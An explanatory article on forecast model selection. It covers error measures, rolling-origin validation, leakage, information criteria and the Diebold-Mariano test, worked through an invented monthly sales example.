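# Choosing between forecast models: validation error, significance tests, and when to use an ensemble instead

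## Forecast errors, validation data and the two questions to answer

Forecast model selection is the choice between several models that predict the same quantity, such as next month's sales, tomorrow's electricity demand or next quarter's inflation. Forecasters usually choose by comparing how far each model's past forecasts fell from what happened. These records are limited and partly a matter of luck, so statisticians have developed tests of whether a difference in accuracy is larger than luck would readily produce. Forecasters can also average the models' forecasts instead of choosing one model. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, treat significance testing and model selection as optional steps that come after the forecaster has divided the data, made the forecasts and summarised their errors.

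In this invented example, a shop has six years of monthly sales figures for one product and wants to forecast the next month's sales at the end of each month. It has three models to choose from, called its candidate pool. The seasonal naive model predicts the same sales as in that month last year. It takes almost no effort to run, so it serves as the benchmark, the simple model that anything more elaborate has to beat. Exponential smoothing tracks the level, trend and seasonal pattern of sales, giving more weight to recent months. The third model is a regression with a coefficient for each of many inputs, such as prices, advertising, holidays, weather and earlier sales.

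The forecast origin is the last month with known sales, and the horizon is the number of months from the origin to the month being forecast, which is one in this case. Models may rank differently at another horizon, because last month's fluctuations matter a lot for forecasting next month but hardly at all for forecasting years ahead.

Most of what follows concerns point forecasts, which are single numbers such as "112 units in January". A quantile forecast is a single number with a probability attached. For example, the 90% quantile forecast is the level that sales should stay below nine times in ten, which is closer to what the shop needs to decide how much stock to hold.

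### Loss and error measures

The forecast error in month $t$ is the outcome minus the forecast, $e_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t$. A loss is the penalty for that error. Squared loss is $e_t^2$ and absolute loss is $|e_t|$, so doubling a miss from 10 units to 20 quadruples the squared loss and doubles the absolute loss. The mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) are the averages of these losses over many forecasts. The square root of the MSE, the RMSE, is in units of sales.

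The choice of loss also determines which forecast is best. Raising a forecast by one unit adds one to the absolute loss when sales are below the forecast and subtracts one when they are above it. These effects balance when sales are equally likely to fall on either side, so the median minimises expected absolute loss. The mean minimises expected squared loss. If a product sells nothing in more than half of all months, its median is zero, and Hewamalage and colleagues warn that absolute loss may then favour a model that forecasts zero every month.

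In an example from *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009), the choice of loss function changes which forecaster scores best. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. One knew the process behind the data and forecast its true mean each day, another always forecast 5, and the third always forecast 0.05. Under squared loss, the informed forecaster did best, with an average loss of 5.07, against 7.61 for the constant 0.05 and 22.73 for the constant 5. Under absolute loss, the constant 0.05 did slightly better than the informed forecaster, 0.96 to 0.97. This happened because the informed forecaster gave the mean, and the distribution was so skewed that its median was less than half its mean. An equally informed forecaster who gave the median scored 0.86.

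So the shop should choose its loss before comparing models, and fit all of them with that loss in mind. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that compare methods by MAE when only their proposed method was trained on absolute loss. But they also report an experiment in which fitting with one measure and evaluating with another made little difference to final accuracy, so the damage may be smaller in ordinary data than in Gneiting's simulation.

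Quantile forecasts need a lopsided loss. For a forecast $q$ at probability level $\alpha$,

$$L_\alpha(q,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

If the shop's 90% quantile forecast for December is 190 units and it sells 182, the loss is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. If it sells 198, the loss is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Because the loss is nine times as large when the forecast is too low, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is the level that sales exceed one time in ten. At $\alpha = 0.5$, errors in both directions have equal weight and the loss is half the absolute error. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) also sets out this special case.

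An MAE of 10 units is excellent for a product that sells 1,000 a month and terrible for one that sells 5. Percentage errors are the traditional remedy, but they break down when actual sales are zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, ran into exactly this with monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, and proposed dividing by the errors of a naive forecast instead. Their mean absolute scaled error (MASE), and its squared-error relative, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), are

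$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+n}|e_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|},\qquad \text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+n}e_t^2}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-m})^2}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of months in the fitting data and $n$ is the number of forecasts under evaluation. Setting $m=1$ gives the naive forecast "same as last month", which the original version of MASE uses. For monthly data with a strong seasonal pattern, $m=12$ gives "same as this month last year". A MASE of 2 means the model's errors are about twice the size of the naive forecast's errors on the fitting data. The naive forecast may have a shorter horizon than the model, so a model forecasting a year ahead can score well above 1 without being bad.

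### Fitting, validation and test data

The shop fits its models to the first four years of data, uses the fifth year as validation data to choose between them, and sets aside the sixth as test data. It forecasts each validation month at the end of the previous month, using only what it knew by then (rolling-origin evaluation). The seasonal naive model has an MAE of 10 units and an RMSE of 12 units on the fitting data, and these are the denominators for MASE and RMSSE respectively.

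| Model | MAE, fitting data | MAE, validation data | RMSE, validation data | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 10.0 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Exponential smoothing | 6.8 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Regression | 3.1 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The regression fits the first four years best by a wide margin, but it has many coefficients and only 48 monthly figures to fit. With 48 coefficients it could generally match every figure exactly, including random variation in particular months that will not recur. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) calls choosing a model only by its fit to history a common "worst practice". The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* makes the general point that only data not used to fit a model can show how accurate its forecasts are.

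A model's validation error is its average loss on the fifth year, and smoothing has the lowest, at 7.5. That figure is probably slightly too low, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has reduced. For an unbiased estimate of next year's accuracy, the shop needs the test error, which comes from the year not used to fit or choose a model. Many textbooks divide the data into only two parts and call the held-out part test data, but once someone has used it to pick a model, it has become validation data.

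### How much of the difference is noise

Smoothing beat the regression by half a unit a month. The monthly errors behind that figure look like this:

| Month | Sales | Seasonal naive error | Smoothing error | Regression error | Loss differential, smoothing minus regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 112 | +10 | +6 | −5 | +1 |
| Feb | 105 | −4 | −9 | −10 | −1 |
| Mar | 124 | +12 | +4 | +9 | −5 |
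| Apr | 130 | +8 | −7 | +8 | −1 |
| May | 138 | +15 | +10 | −6 | +4 |
| Jun | 151 | +6 | −3 | −11 | −8 |
| Jul | 160 | +14 | +8 | +3 | +5 |
| Aug | 155 | +9 | +5 | −8 | −3 |
| Sep | 140 | −5 | −12 | +7 | +5 |
| Oct | 133 | +11 | +2 | −9 | −7 |
| Nov | 147 | +16 | +9 | −4 | +5 |
| Dec | 182 | +22 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

The last column holds the loss differential, $d_t = L(e_{1,t}) - L(e_{2,t})$, which is one forecast's loss minus the other's for the same month. Here the loss is the absolute error, and the differential averages −0.5. Smoothing did better in seven months and the regression in five, but without June the regression has the lower MAE.

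A significance test quantifies this fragility. It starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. For two forecasts, the natural null hypothesis is equal predictive accuracy, meaning that the expected loss differential is zero and the observed average differs from zero only by chance. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) emphasize the role of those other assumptions in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Researchers conventionally choose a cut-off in advance, usually 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it.

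The twelve differentials have a standard deviation of 4.66, so their mean has a standard error of 4.66/√12 = 1.35. The observed mean is 0.37 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.72. This calculation treats the months as independent, which sales figures seldom are. The Diebold-Mariano test, the standard tool for such comparisons, allows for errors that are correlated over time (Diebold and Mariano, 1995, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*).

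A p-value of 0.72 does not mean a 72% chance that the two models are equally good, and Greenland and colleagues stress that a large p-value is not evidence of equality either. With the shop's data, the same calculation against the seasonal naive model gives p = 0.03 for smoothing and p = 0.10 for the regression. If "not significantly different" meant "equally accurate", the regression would be as accurate as both smoothing and the seasonal naive model, even though those two differed from each other.

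A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It contains the values of the expected differential that a test at the 0.05 cut-off would not reject. Here it runs from 3.5 units a month in favour of smoothing to 2.5 in favour of the regression, so the twelve months of data are compatible with either model being clearly better.

A test's size is how often it rejects a true null hypothesis, which should be 5% with a cut-off of 0.05. Its power is how often it rejects a false one. Suppose that smoothing really is better by half a unit a month and that the differentials are as noisy as in the table. With twelve months of data, the test would detect the difference about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The shop would need about 680 months of data, or 57 years, to reach 80% power.

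### Deciding and inferring

The shop's record is relevant to two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which forecast to use next month. The second is whether the observed difference in accuracy would persist if the shop could keep collecting data from similar months.

The first question is a decision, and Gneiting treats point forecasting as one in which the forecaster picks the action with the lowest expected loss, without using a significance level. The shop has to order some quantity for January even if the difference between the models isn't significant. If the models cost the same to run and nothing else is known about them, the shop should use smoothing because it has the lowest estimated loss, whether p is 0.72 or 0.01. Picking the regression would go against the evidence, however weak that evidence is.

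The other question is whether we can infer that smoothing forecasts this product better than regression, and the half unit is too little evidence to support that claim. In some cases theory alone shows that an observed advantage is luck. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each change is pure noise around zero, no forecast can be expected to beat "same as last month". A complex model may still have the lower error over a given year, but only by chance, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out.

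A difference between models can also be well established but too small to matter. A chain with thousands of shops might have very strong evidence that the regression is better by a twentieth of a unit per month, and still decide not to buy the weather data it needs. Greenland and colleagues make the same point about large studies, where trivial effects easily reach significance.

People often advise using the simpler or cheaper model when models do not differ significantly, and Hewamalage and colleagues give a version of this advice. It mixes the two questions, but it is sound when the confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out a costly difference. With an interval as wide as the shop's, the lack of significance mostly reflects a lack of data, and the cheaper model may be much worse.

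### The option of averaging

The shop can average the forecasts instead of picking one model. For January the three forecasts were 102, 106 and 117. Their mean is 108.3, which misses the actual 112 by 3.7 units, less than any of the three on its own. Over the whole validation year this equal-weight average has an MAE of 5.9, against 7.5 for smoothing, even though the weakest model gets a third of the weight. In many months some forecasts were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled. The numbers here are invented and make the improvement look easier to get than it is. With real data, an average can do worse than the best model in it.

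A forecast that combines several models in this way is called an ensemble, or forecast combination. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. The modern literature starts with *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969), which combined two sets of airline passenger forecasts and argued that discarding the worse forecast may have some merit for analysis but is unwise when the aim is to forecast as well as possible.

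## Choosing the model with the lowest validation error

Averaging competes with a simpler rule, which is to use the model with the lowest validation error. The forecaster goes back to a run of past dates, forecasts from each date with every model, using only the data available at the time, and keeps the model with the lowest average loss. For model $j$, forecast origins $t_1,\dots,t_n$ and horizon $h$, the validation error is

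$$\bar L_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_{t_i+h}-\hat y_{j,\,t_i+h\mid t_i}\big),$$

where $\hat y_{j,\,t_i+h\mid t_i}$ is the model's forecast for month $t_i+h$, made in month $t_i$. The arithmetic is easy, but the forecaster has to make several choices before doing it, and some of them can change the winner.

### Matching the horizon to the use

The forecast horizon should match the lead time of the decision. The shop orders at the end of each month for the next one, so it scores one-month-ahead forecasts. If its supplier needed three months' notice, the order for January would depend on a forecast made at the end of October, and the model with the lowest one-month-ahead error might not be the most accurate three months ahead.

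Validating at the horizon of use isn't always best, though. *Review of automated time series forecasting pipelines* (2022) describes an evaluation by Fildes and Petropoulos of four selection rules. One selected the model with the lowest squared error one step ahead on the fitting data. The other three used percentage errors on held-out data: one step ahead, at the horizon of use, and averaged over horizons 1 to 18. Averaging over all 18 horizons worked better than validating one step ahead or at the horizon of use, probably because it uses many more errors, which makes the comparison less noisy. But models can rank differently at short and long horizons, and an average over very different horizons may not describe any of them well.

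### Rolling the origin

The quickest evaluation uses a fixed origin, meaning that all the forecasts are made from the same date. The shop would fit its models to the first four years and forecast all twelve months of the fifth year from the end of year four. Each model would then have only one forecast at each horizon, so the one-month-ahead comparison would depend on January alone. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, warns that an outlier or a shift in level can then make a poor model beat a more appropriate one.

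In a rolling-origin evaluation, the shop forecasts January from December, then adds January's sales to its data and forecasts February, and so on through the year. This gives twelve one-month-ahead forecasts from different seasons. Moving the origin forward one period at a time gives the most forecasts, which is why *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, uses that step. Starting earlier also adds origins but leaves less data for the first fits. If the shop started at the end of its second year, it would have 36 validation forecasts instead of twelve, but the first smoothing model would have to estimate the yearly pattern from two examples of each month.

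A large number of forecasts can hold less information than it seems to. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) forecasts the next 30 days for 38 houses from each of 48 origins, spaced seven days apart in its test period, which makes 54,720 forecasts per model. But neighbouring 30-day forecasts share 23 days, and the whole period has room for only eleven that don't overlap. All 48 origins are also Sundays, so every next-day forecast is for a Monday, and the next-day scores can't show whether a model forecasts Fridays badly. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses 400-day windows that advance one day at a time. Neighbouring windows share 399 days, so the paper does not count them as independent replications.

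At each new origin, the fitting data can grow (an expanding window) or stay the same length by dropping the oldest month (a fixed window, which many forecasters call a rolling window). According to *The cost of ensembling*, most practitioners favour the expanding window, especially for short series, because it uses the whole history. A fixed window makes more sense when the oldest data come from conditions that no longer hold. Hewamalage and colleagues expect the choice to matter little for exponential smoothing, which already gives distant months little weight. They think dropping old data may help machine-learning models that cannot otherwise distinguish old examples from recent ones. For a short series, they mention the compromise of letting the window grow at first and fixing its length later.

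### How often to refit

The shop can refit a model at every origin, estimating its coefficients again, or keep the coefficients and only feed in the latest sales. Forecasters normally refit exponential smoothing every time, but refitting a large machine-learning model that often may take too much computation and may also be unnecessary. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) studied global models, which are fitted to many products at once, and found that periodic retraining gave forecasts at least as accurate as continuous retraining did.

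In validation, the shop should refit its models as often as it would in use, because the refitting schedule can affect how they rank. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, compared three models of daily PM10, a measure of particles in the air. The models were a rule that repeats the last observed value, a seasonal statistical model (SARIMA), and XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many decision trees. They evaluated the models twice on the same dates, taken from the last two years of each station's record. In one evaluation, they fitted each model once, on the first 75% of the earlier history. In the other, they refitted every month. The best model differed between the two evaluations at more than half of the seven forecast horizons for 35.3% of 425 European stations and 31.5% of 365 American ones.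 With nine models instead of three, the European figure rose to 60.2%.

Stale data could explain part of this, but Monahan and da Silva concluded that it was not the main cause after also running a version without the gap between training and evaluation, which was 637 days at the median European station. Their study followed up a case at one Spanish station described in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026). Under a single split, XGBoost looked uniformly better than repeating the last value, but SARIMA beat XGBoost at every horizon in a rolling-origin evaluation.

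Monahan and da Silva found that even moving the monthly refit date by fifteen days changed the winner at 4.9% of European stations and 6.3% of American ones. On their scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 2 (a complete reversal), the European rankings moved by 0.23. In an earlier attempt, the shift had also changed which dates they scored, and the rankings moved by 0.72. So all candidates must forecast the same months, or the comparison will mostly reflect the difference in months. The rankings also moved more at stations where the models had similar accuracy, so this instability is greatest where a wrong choice tends to add the least error.

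### Leakage

Leakage is the use of information that nobody would have had at the forecast origin. The shop's regression uses weather as an input, so validating its December forecast with December's actual weather would give it information that was unavailable in November. The shop should instead use the weather forecast available in November, or the previous month's weather. Leakage like this also favors the regression in the choice between models, because the seasonal naive model has no weather input and gains nothing.

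Hewamalage and colleagues list other, less visible leaks. One is smoothing or normalising the whole series before splitting it, which carries later values into earlier ones. They also describe a one-day-ahead model that needs totals for the full day. It can't be run before midnight, so if the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they get it on the day it covers, and the model is effectively a same-day model.

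Agencies revise official statistics, which creates another problem. A forecaster who downloads today's figures for last spring gets revised numbers that were not available then. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) therefore reconstructs the data as they stood at each forecast origin.

### Shuffled data or time order

Ordinary k-fold cross-validation is the usual method in machine learning. The analyst shuffles the observations, divides them into perhaps ten groups, and predicts each group with a model fitted to the other nine. This uses every observation for both fitting and validation, which helps when data are scarce. With a time series, though, the model is fitted to some observations that come after the ones it predicts.

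Shuffling the data for cross-validation is less harmful than it sounds for some models. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that it is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own recent values, provided that their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors are correlated, the model has missed part of the pattern and cross-validation will make it look too accurate. Shuffling is unsuitable for exponential smoothing, which needs an unbroken series.

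Real series also often drift or change level. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, found that cross-validation could work on stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time. On real series with several sources of change, evaluations that kept the time order gave the most accurate error estimates. Hewamalage and colleagues object that some of the models in that comparison could not handle a changing series. They still recommend time-ordered validation for most series, and k-fold cross-validation with checks for correlated errors for short ones. No validation scheme helps if the level of sales jumps after the last observation.

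Choosing a model is also easier than estimating its error, because a bias that affects all models equally doesn't change their ranking. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested model selection on 3,111 series, most of them daily. For each series, they used ten validation schemes on the first 70% of the data to choose among 50 models, and checked the choices on the remaining 30%. With the best schemes, the selected model's error was typically 0.28% above that of the best model in the pool, compared with 0.32% for ordinary shuffled cross-validation. A single split into fitting and validation data did worst, at 0.58%, although in one experiment that compared selection with ensembles, selection did best with a single validation window. All 50 models were autoregressive, a kind that suits shuffling, so the result for shuffled data may not carry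 over to the shop's pool.

### Refitting the winner and testing it

The shop has chosen exponential smoothing because it had the lowest error in the fifth year. It now refits the model on all five years and forecasts the sixth year month by month. The average loss over those months is the model's test error. The shop then refits on all six years and starts making the forecasts it will use. The coefficients change at each refit, so the shop has selected only the type of model, its inputs, the window and the refitting schedule.

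The model's inputs and settings have to be final before the test starts. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* recommends choosing them in a development period and freezing them before the last evaluation period. The electricity study similarly reserves the 180 days before its test period for tuning. If the shop dislikes the sixth-year results and changes the model, it has no unused data left to test the new version.

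### Information criteria

An information criterion makes it possible to choose between models without validation data. It starts from how well a model fits the history and adds a penalty for each parameter the forecaster had to estimate. The common ones are Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a version of it corrected for small samples (AICc), and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{AIC}=-2\ln\hat{\mathcal L}+2k,\qquad \text{AICc}=\text{AIC}+\frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1},\qquad \text{BIC}=-2\ln\hat{\mathcal L}+k\ln n.$$

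Here $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of observations in the fitting data, and $\hat{\mathcal L}$ the likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the fitted model. The forecaster picks the model with the lowest value. When errors are normally distributed, $-2\ln\hat{\mathcal L}$ is $n$ times the logarithm of the mean squared error on the fitting data, plus a constant.

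Suppose the shop wants to know whether its smoothing model needs a trend. With monthly seasonality, the model has 15 parameters without a trend and 17 with one. On 48 months of data, AIC selects the trend if it cuts the squared error by more than 8%. BIC requires 15%, and AICc requires 18%, because 17 parameters is a lot for 48 observations. On much longer series, AICc nearly matches AIC, and BIC is the strictest of the three.

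AIC lets the shop fit each model just once, using all its data. In large samples, Hewamalage and colleagues note, minimising AIC amounts to minimising the squared error of one-step-ahead forecasts on new data. But the likelihoods must be calculated in the same way from the same data. The shop therefore can't use AIC to compare exponential smoothing with ARIMA, another family of statistical models, and it still needs validation to compare smoothing with its regression. For a complex machine-learning model, it isn't clear what number to use for $k$. AIC's link to one-step forecasts is also a drawback when forecasting further ahead. *Improving forecasting by subsampling seasonal time series* (2021) cites Fildes and Petropoulos for the claim that validation is better for this reason, and adds that validation needs longer series and more computing.

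Neither approach is clearly better. *Model combinations through revised base-rates* (2021) compared BIC with validation on 95,434 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. The differences were small, and BIC did better overall. *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* (2023) compared several criteria within the exponential smoothing family and found that they often selected different models. It also found that choosing by plain error on the fitting data could work well, particularly when the error was measured only on the most recent observations. This last result probably depends on the models being small. The shop's regression had by far the lowest error on the fitting data, but not the lowest validation error.

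AICc can select the wrong model even when the true model is among the candidates. *The Simulacrum* (2026) generated series from eight forms of exponential smoothing and tried to recover the form from the data. AICc strongly tended to select a trend where there was none. It identified the seasonal period with an overall accuracy of 94.5%, compared with 97.8% for a neural network trained on simulated series. Both figures are best cases, because real sales don't come from one of eight known formulas.

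### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose ten models each have a true error of 100, and validation measures each error with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 5. On average, the lowest of the ten measurements is 1.54 standard deviations below the true error. The selected model therefore has a validation error of about 100 − 1.54 × 5 = 92.3, but its expected error on new data is still 100. Each measurement is unbiased, but choosing the lowest one favors a model whose error was underestimated by chance, and that chance advantage doesn't carry over to new data.

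The noise is rarely independent, because a freak month tends to hurt all the models at once. If the correlation between any two models' noise is 0.75, three quarters of the noise variance is common to all ten and cannot affect which model wins. The rest has a standard deviation of 5 × √0.25 = 2.5, so the winner shows about 96.2. The gap also depends on how many models the forecaster tries:

| Equally good models, true error 100 | Winner's average validation error, independent noise | Winner's average validation error, noise correlated at 0.75 |
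|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 96.2 |
| 50 | 88.8 | 94.4 |
| 100 | 87.5 | 93.7 |

Every setting the forecaster tried counts as a model here, including those left out of the write-up. Using four times as many independent forecast origins would halve the noise in the validation errors. It would also halve the gap between the selected model's validation error and its expected error on new data.

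The same luck inflates the winner's lead over the benchmark. If the benchmark's true error is also 100 and its noise is independent, the best of ten models will seem to beat it by 7.7 on average, even though the two are equally accurate.

Selection is more useful when the models' true errors differ. Suppose the true errors of the ten models vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 5 as before. The selected model then has an average validation error of 89.1 and an average true error of 94.6. Its true error is about 5.4 higher than its validation error, but also about 5.4 lower than that of a model picked at random. The best of the ten would have a true error of 92.3 on average, but the forecaster has no sure way of knowing which model that is.

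### The chance of picking the better model

With two models, validation picks the better one whenever the average loss differential has the right sign. If the better model's expected loss is lower by $\delta$, the differentials have standard deviation $\sigma_d$, and the $n$ origins are independent, the chance is approximately

$$P(\text{better model chosen})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{\sigma_d}\right),$$

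where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With a mean difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance is 66% at 4 origins, 84% at 25 and 98% at 100. Origins that overlap count for less. If 25 of them carry only as much information as 8 independent ones, the chance falls from 84% to 71%.

The formula uses the spread of the differences between the two models' losses, which can be much smaller than the spread of either model's losses. Suppose each model's loss has a standard deviation of 10. If the two losses are uncorrelated, the differences have a standard deviation of 14.1, and 25 origins give a 76% chance of the right choice. If the correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the differences falls to 4.5 and the chance rises to 99%. This is another reason to score both models on the same months,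 because a month's difficulty then largely cancels out of the differences.

If smoothing's error really is half a unit lower than the regression's and the noise stays the same, the shop has a 64% chance of choosing smoothing with twelve months of data. About 62 months would raise that to 80%, assuming the months are independent. A significance test would need 680 months for 80% power, because a significant result requires a measured difference large enough to be unlikely by chance, while the shop chooses smoothing whenever its measured error is lower.

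The shop is most likely to choose the wrong model when the models are close in accuracy, but the mistake also adds the least error then. In the example with a mean difference of 2, the shop would choose wrongly 34% of the time with 4 origins, so its expected error would be 0.7 units higher than if it always chose the better model. With a coin toss, it would be 1 unit higher.

Cerqueira and colleagues also found, on real data, that validation often misses the best model but usually loses little accuracy as a result. Their validation schemes picked the best of the 50 models for only 7% to 10% of the series, against 2% for a random choice. The typical loss in accuracy was still only a fraction of a percent, probably in part because many of the models were versions of the same few methods with different settings. However, every scheme had large losses on some series. The typical loss was also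 larger for series with fewer than 1,000 observations (the shop has 72), ranging from about 1.2% with the best scheme to 2.25% with a single split.

For these shorter series, Cerqueira and colleagues suggest leaving out the earliest origins, where the models have little data to learn from and may behave differently from the model the forecaster will finally use. Their evidence is weak. Leaving out early origins cut the typical loss from 1.44% to 1.30% when they chose by a model's average rank across the validation periods, but the loss stayed at 1.39% when they chose by average error.

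A firm with many products can pool their forecast errors and choose one model for all of them, which gives it more data than choosing a model for each series separately. However, Fildes and Petropoulos (2013) note in *An evaluation of simple forecasting model selection rules* that no single method is best for every series.

### Judging forecasts before the outcomes are known

Petropoulos and Siemsen (2022), in *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, propose a way to use more of the information in a short record, based on how people choose between forecasts. If a product has sold best every December and a model forecasts a flat line for next year, a planner can reject that forecast immediately. Validation and information criteria make no use of this mismatch, because they only compare a forecast with the outcome for the same date. Petropoulos and Siemsen's criterion, representativeness,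 compares a model's forecasts of the future with past values, and favours the model whose forecasts look most like a continuation of the patterns in the data.

Petropoulos and Siemsen used simulated series with a known structure to measure how often representativeness, validation and AICc picked the right model from two exponential smoothing models, one with the right components and one without. Each series had a level of 100 plus random noise. Some also had a trend of 2 units per period, a seasonal rise of 10 units in every other period, or both. They simulated 1,000 series for each combination of length (20 or 80 observations) and noise level (standard deviations from 0 to 50). For representativeness and validation, they used absolute errors and forecasts up to 10 periods ahead.

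When the series had a seasonal pattern that one model lacked, representativeness picked the right model more often than the other two criteria, especially with 20 observations. It also detected trends better in the short series, but with 80 observations the three criteria were almost equal.

The mathematics of AICc shows why it struggles here. If we ignore errors in estimating the parameters, Petropoulos and Siemsen's derivation implies that AICc favours the seasonal model, on average, only when

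$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{4\sigma^2}\right)>\frac{2(n-1)}{(n-2)(n-3)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the size of the seasonal rise and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. For a rise of 10 units and 20 observations, this fails once the noise exceeds about 14. With 80 observations the limit is about 31. The matching condition for a trend of 2 units per period gives a limit of about 32 with only 20 observations, because a trend adds up over time and a seasonal rise does not. Beyond these limits the pattern is still there, but the improvement in fit no longer pays for the extra parameters.

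Without a penalty for complexity, a forecaster is more likely to mistake noise for a pattern. When the simulated series had neither trend nor seasonality, representativeness and validation both selected the more complex model more often than AICc did. Both methods did better with more data, but AICc was still better even with 80 observations.

Petropoulos and Siemsen expect smaller differences in practice, because real patterns change over time, while the simulated ones were fixed. They also tested the criterion on real series, from a collection of 103,830 that ranges from yearly to hourly data, and report that it can improve forecasts. Its weakness is that it penalizes forecasts that differ from the past, even when they are right. If a competitor opens next door and the shop's sales are about to drop, the model that correctly forecasts the drop will look less like the past than the models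 that miss it.

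## Testing whether two forecasts differ in accuracy

Smoothing's lead of half a unit a month over the regression was only 0.37 standard errors from zero, but that calculation treated the twelve months as independent. The Diebold-Mariano test also divides the average loss differential by its standard error, but without assuming independence. Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating that standard error from a short record.

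### The test statistic

With $n$ forecasts from each model, the average loss differential is $\bar d=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n d_t$. The forecaster needs the variance of $\bar d$ to judge whether it is farther from zero than chance alone would likely produce.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. Among $n$ differentials there are $n$ variances and, at each lag $j$, $n-j$ pairs of months that lie $j$ months apart, each of which counts twice. Writing $\gamma_0$ for the variance of $d_t$ and $\gamma_j$ for its autocovariance at lag $j$, and dividing by $n^2$ because $\bar d$ is an average, gives

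$$\text{Var}(\bar d)=\frac1n\left[\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac jn\right)\gamma_j\right].$$

If the autocovariances fade quickly enough, the bracket approaches the long-run variance as $n$ grows:

$$\omega^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j.$$

A central limit theorem then makes $\sqrt n\,(\bar d-E(d_t))$ approximately normal with variance $\omega^2$. Under the null hypothesis of equal predictive accuracy, $E(d_t)$ is zero, so dividing by an estimate $\hat\omega$ gives a statistic with a known distribution in large samples:

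$$DM=\frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d}{\hat\omega}\;\to\;N(0,1).$$

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal accuracy when $DM$ lies outside ±1.96, and the sign shows which forecast had the lower loss.

When the differentials are independent, only $\gamma_0$ remains and this is the ordinary test of a mean. Diebold and Lopez (1995) point out in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* that even weak autocorrelation can matter because the terms accumulate. For example, if the first five autocorrelations are 0.1 each and the rest are zero, the long-run variance is twice the ordinary variance and the standard error is 41% larger. A statistic of 2.5 that ignored the autocorrelation should have been about 1.8.

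Regressing $d_t$ on a constant, with standard errors that allow for autocorrelation, gives the same statistic. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, notes that this makes the test easy to extend. For example, the shop could add a variable for holiday months to see whether its regression forecasting model is more accurate when advertising is heavy and smoothing is more accurate the rest of the year.

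### What has to be true of the loss differential

Diebold puts three conditions on the loss differential. Its mean must be the same at every date, its autocovariance must depend only on how far apart two dates are, and its variance must be finite and positive. The normal limit also requires the autocorrelation to decay fast enough for the sum in $\omega^2$ to converge.

These conditions apply to the differential, and the forecast errors themselves need not meet them. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (Diebold and Mariano, 1991) allows errors that are biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two forecasts, and the loss need not be squared or even symmetric. Correlation between the forecasts' errors does no harm, because shared errors largely cancel in the differential. Diebold gives an extreme case in which both losses contain the same component, which drifts without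 settling around a mean. The differential is still well behaved, provided the component enters both losses equally.

The forecasts can come from surveys, betting markets or a manager's judgment as well as from models. Diebold insists that the test compares forecasts, not models.

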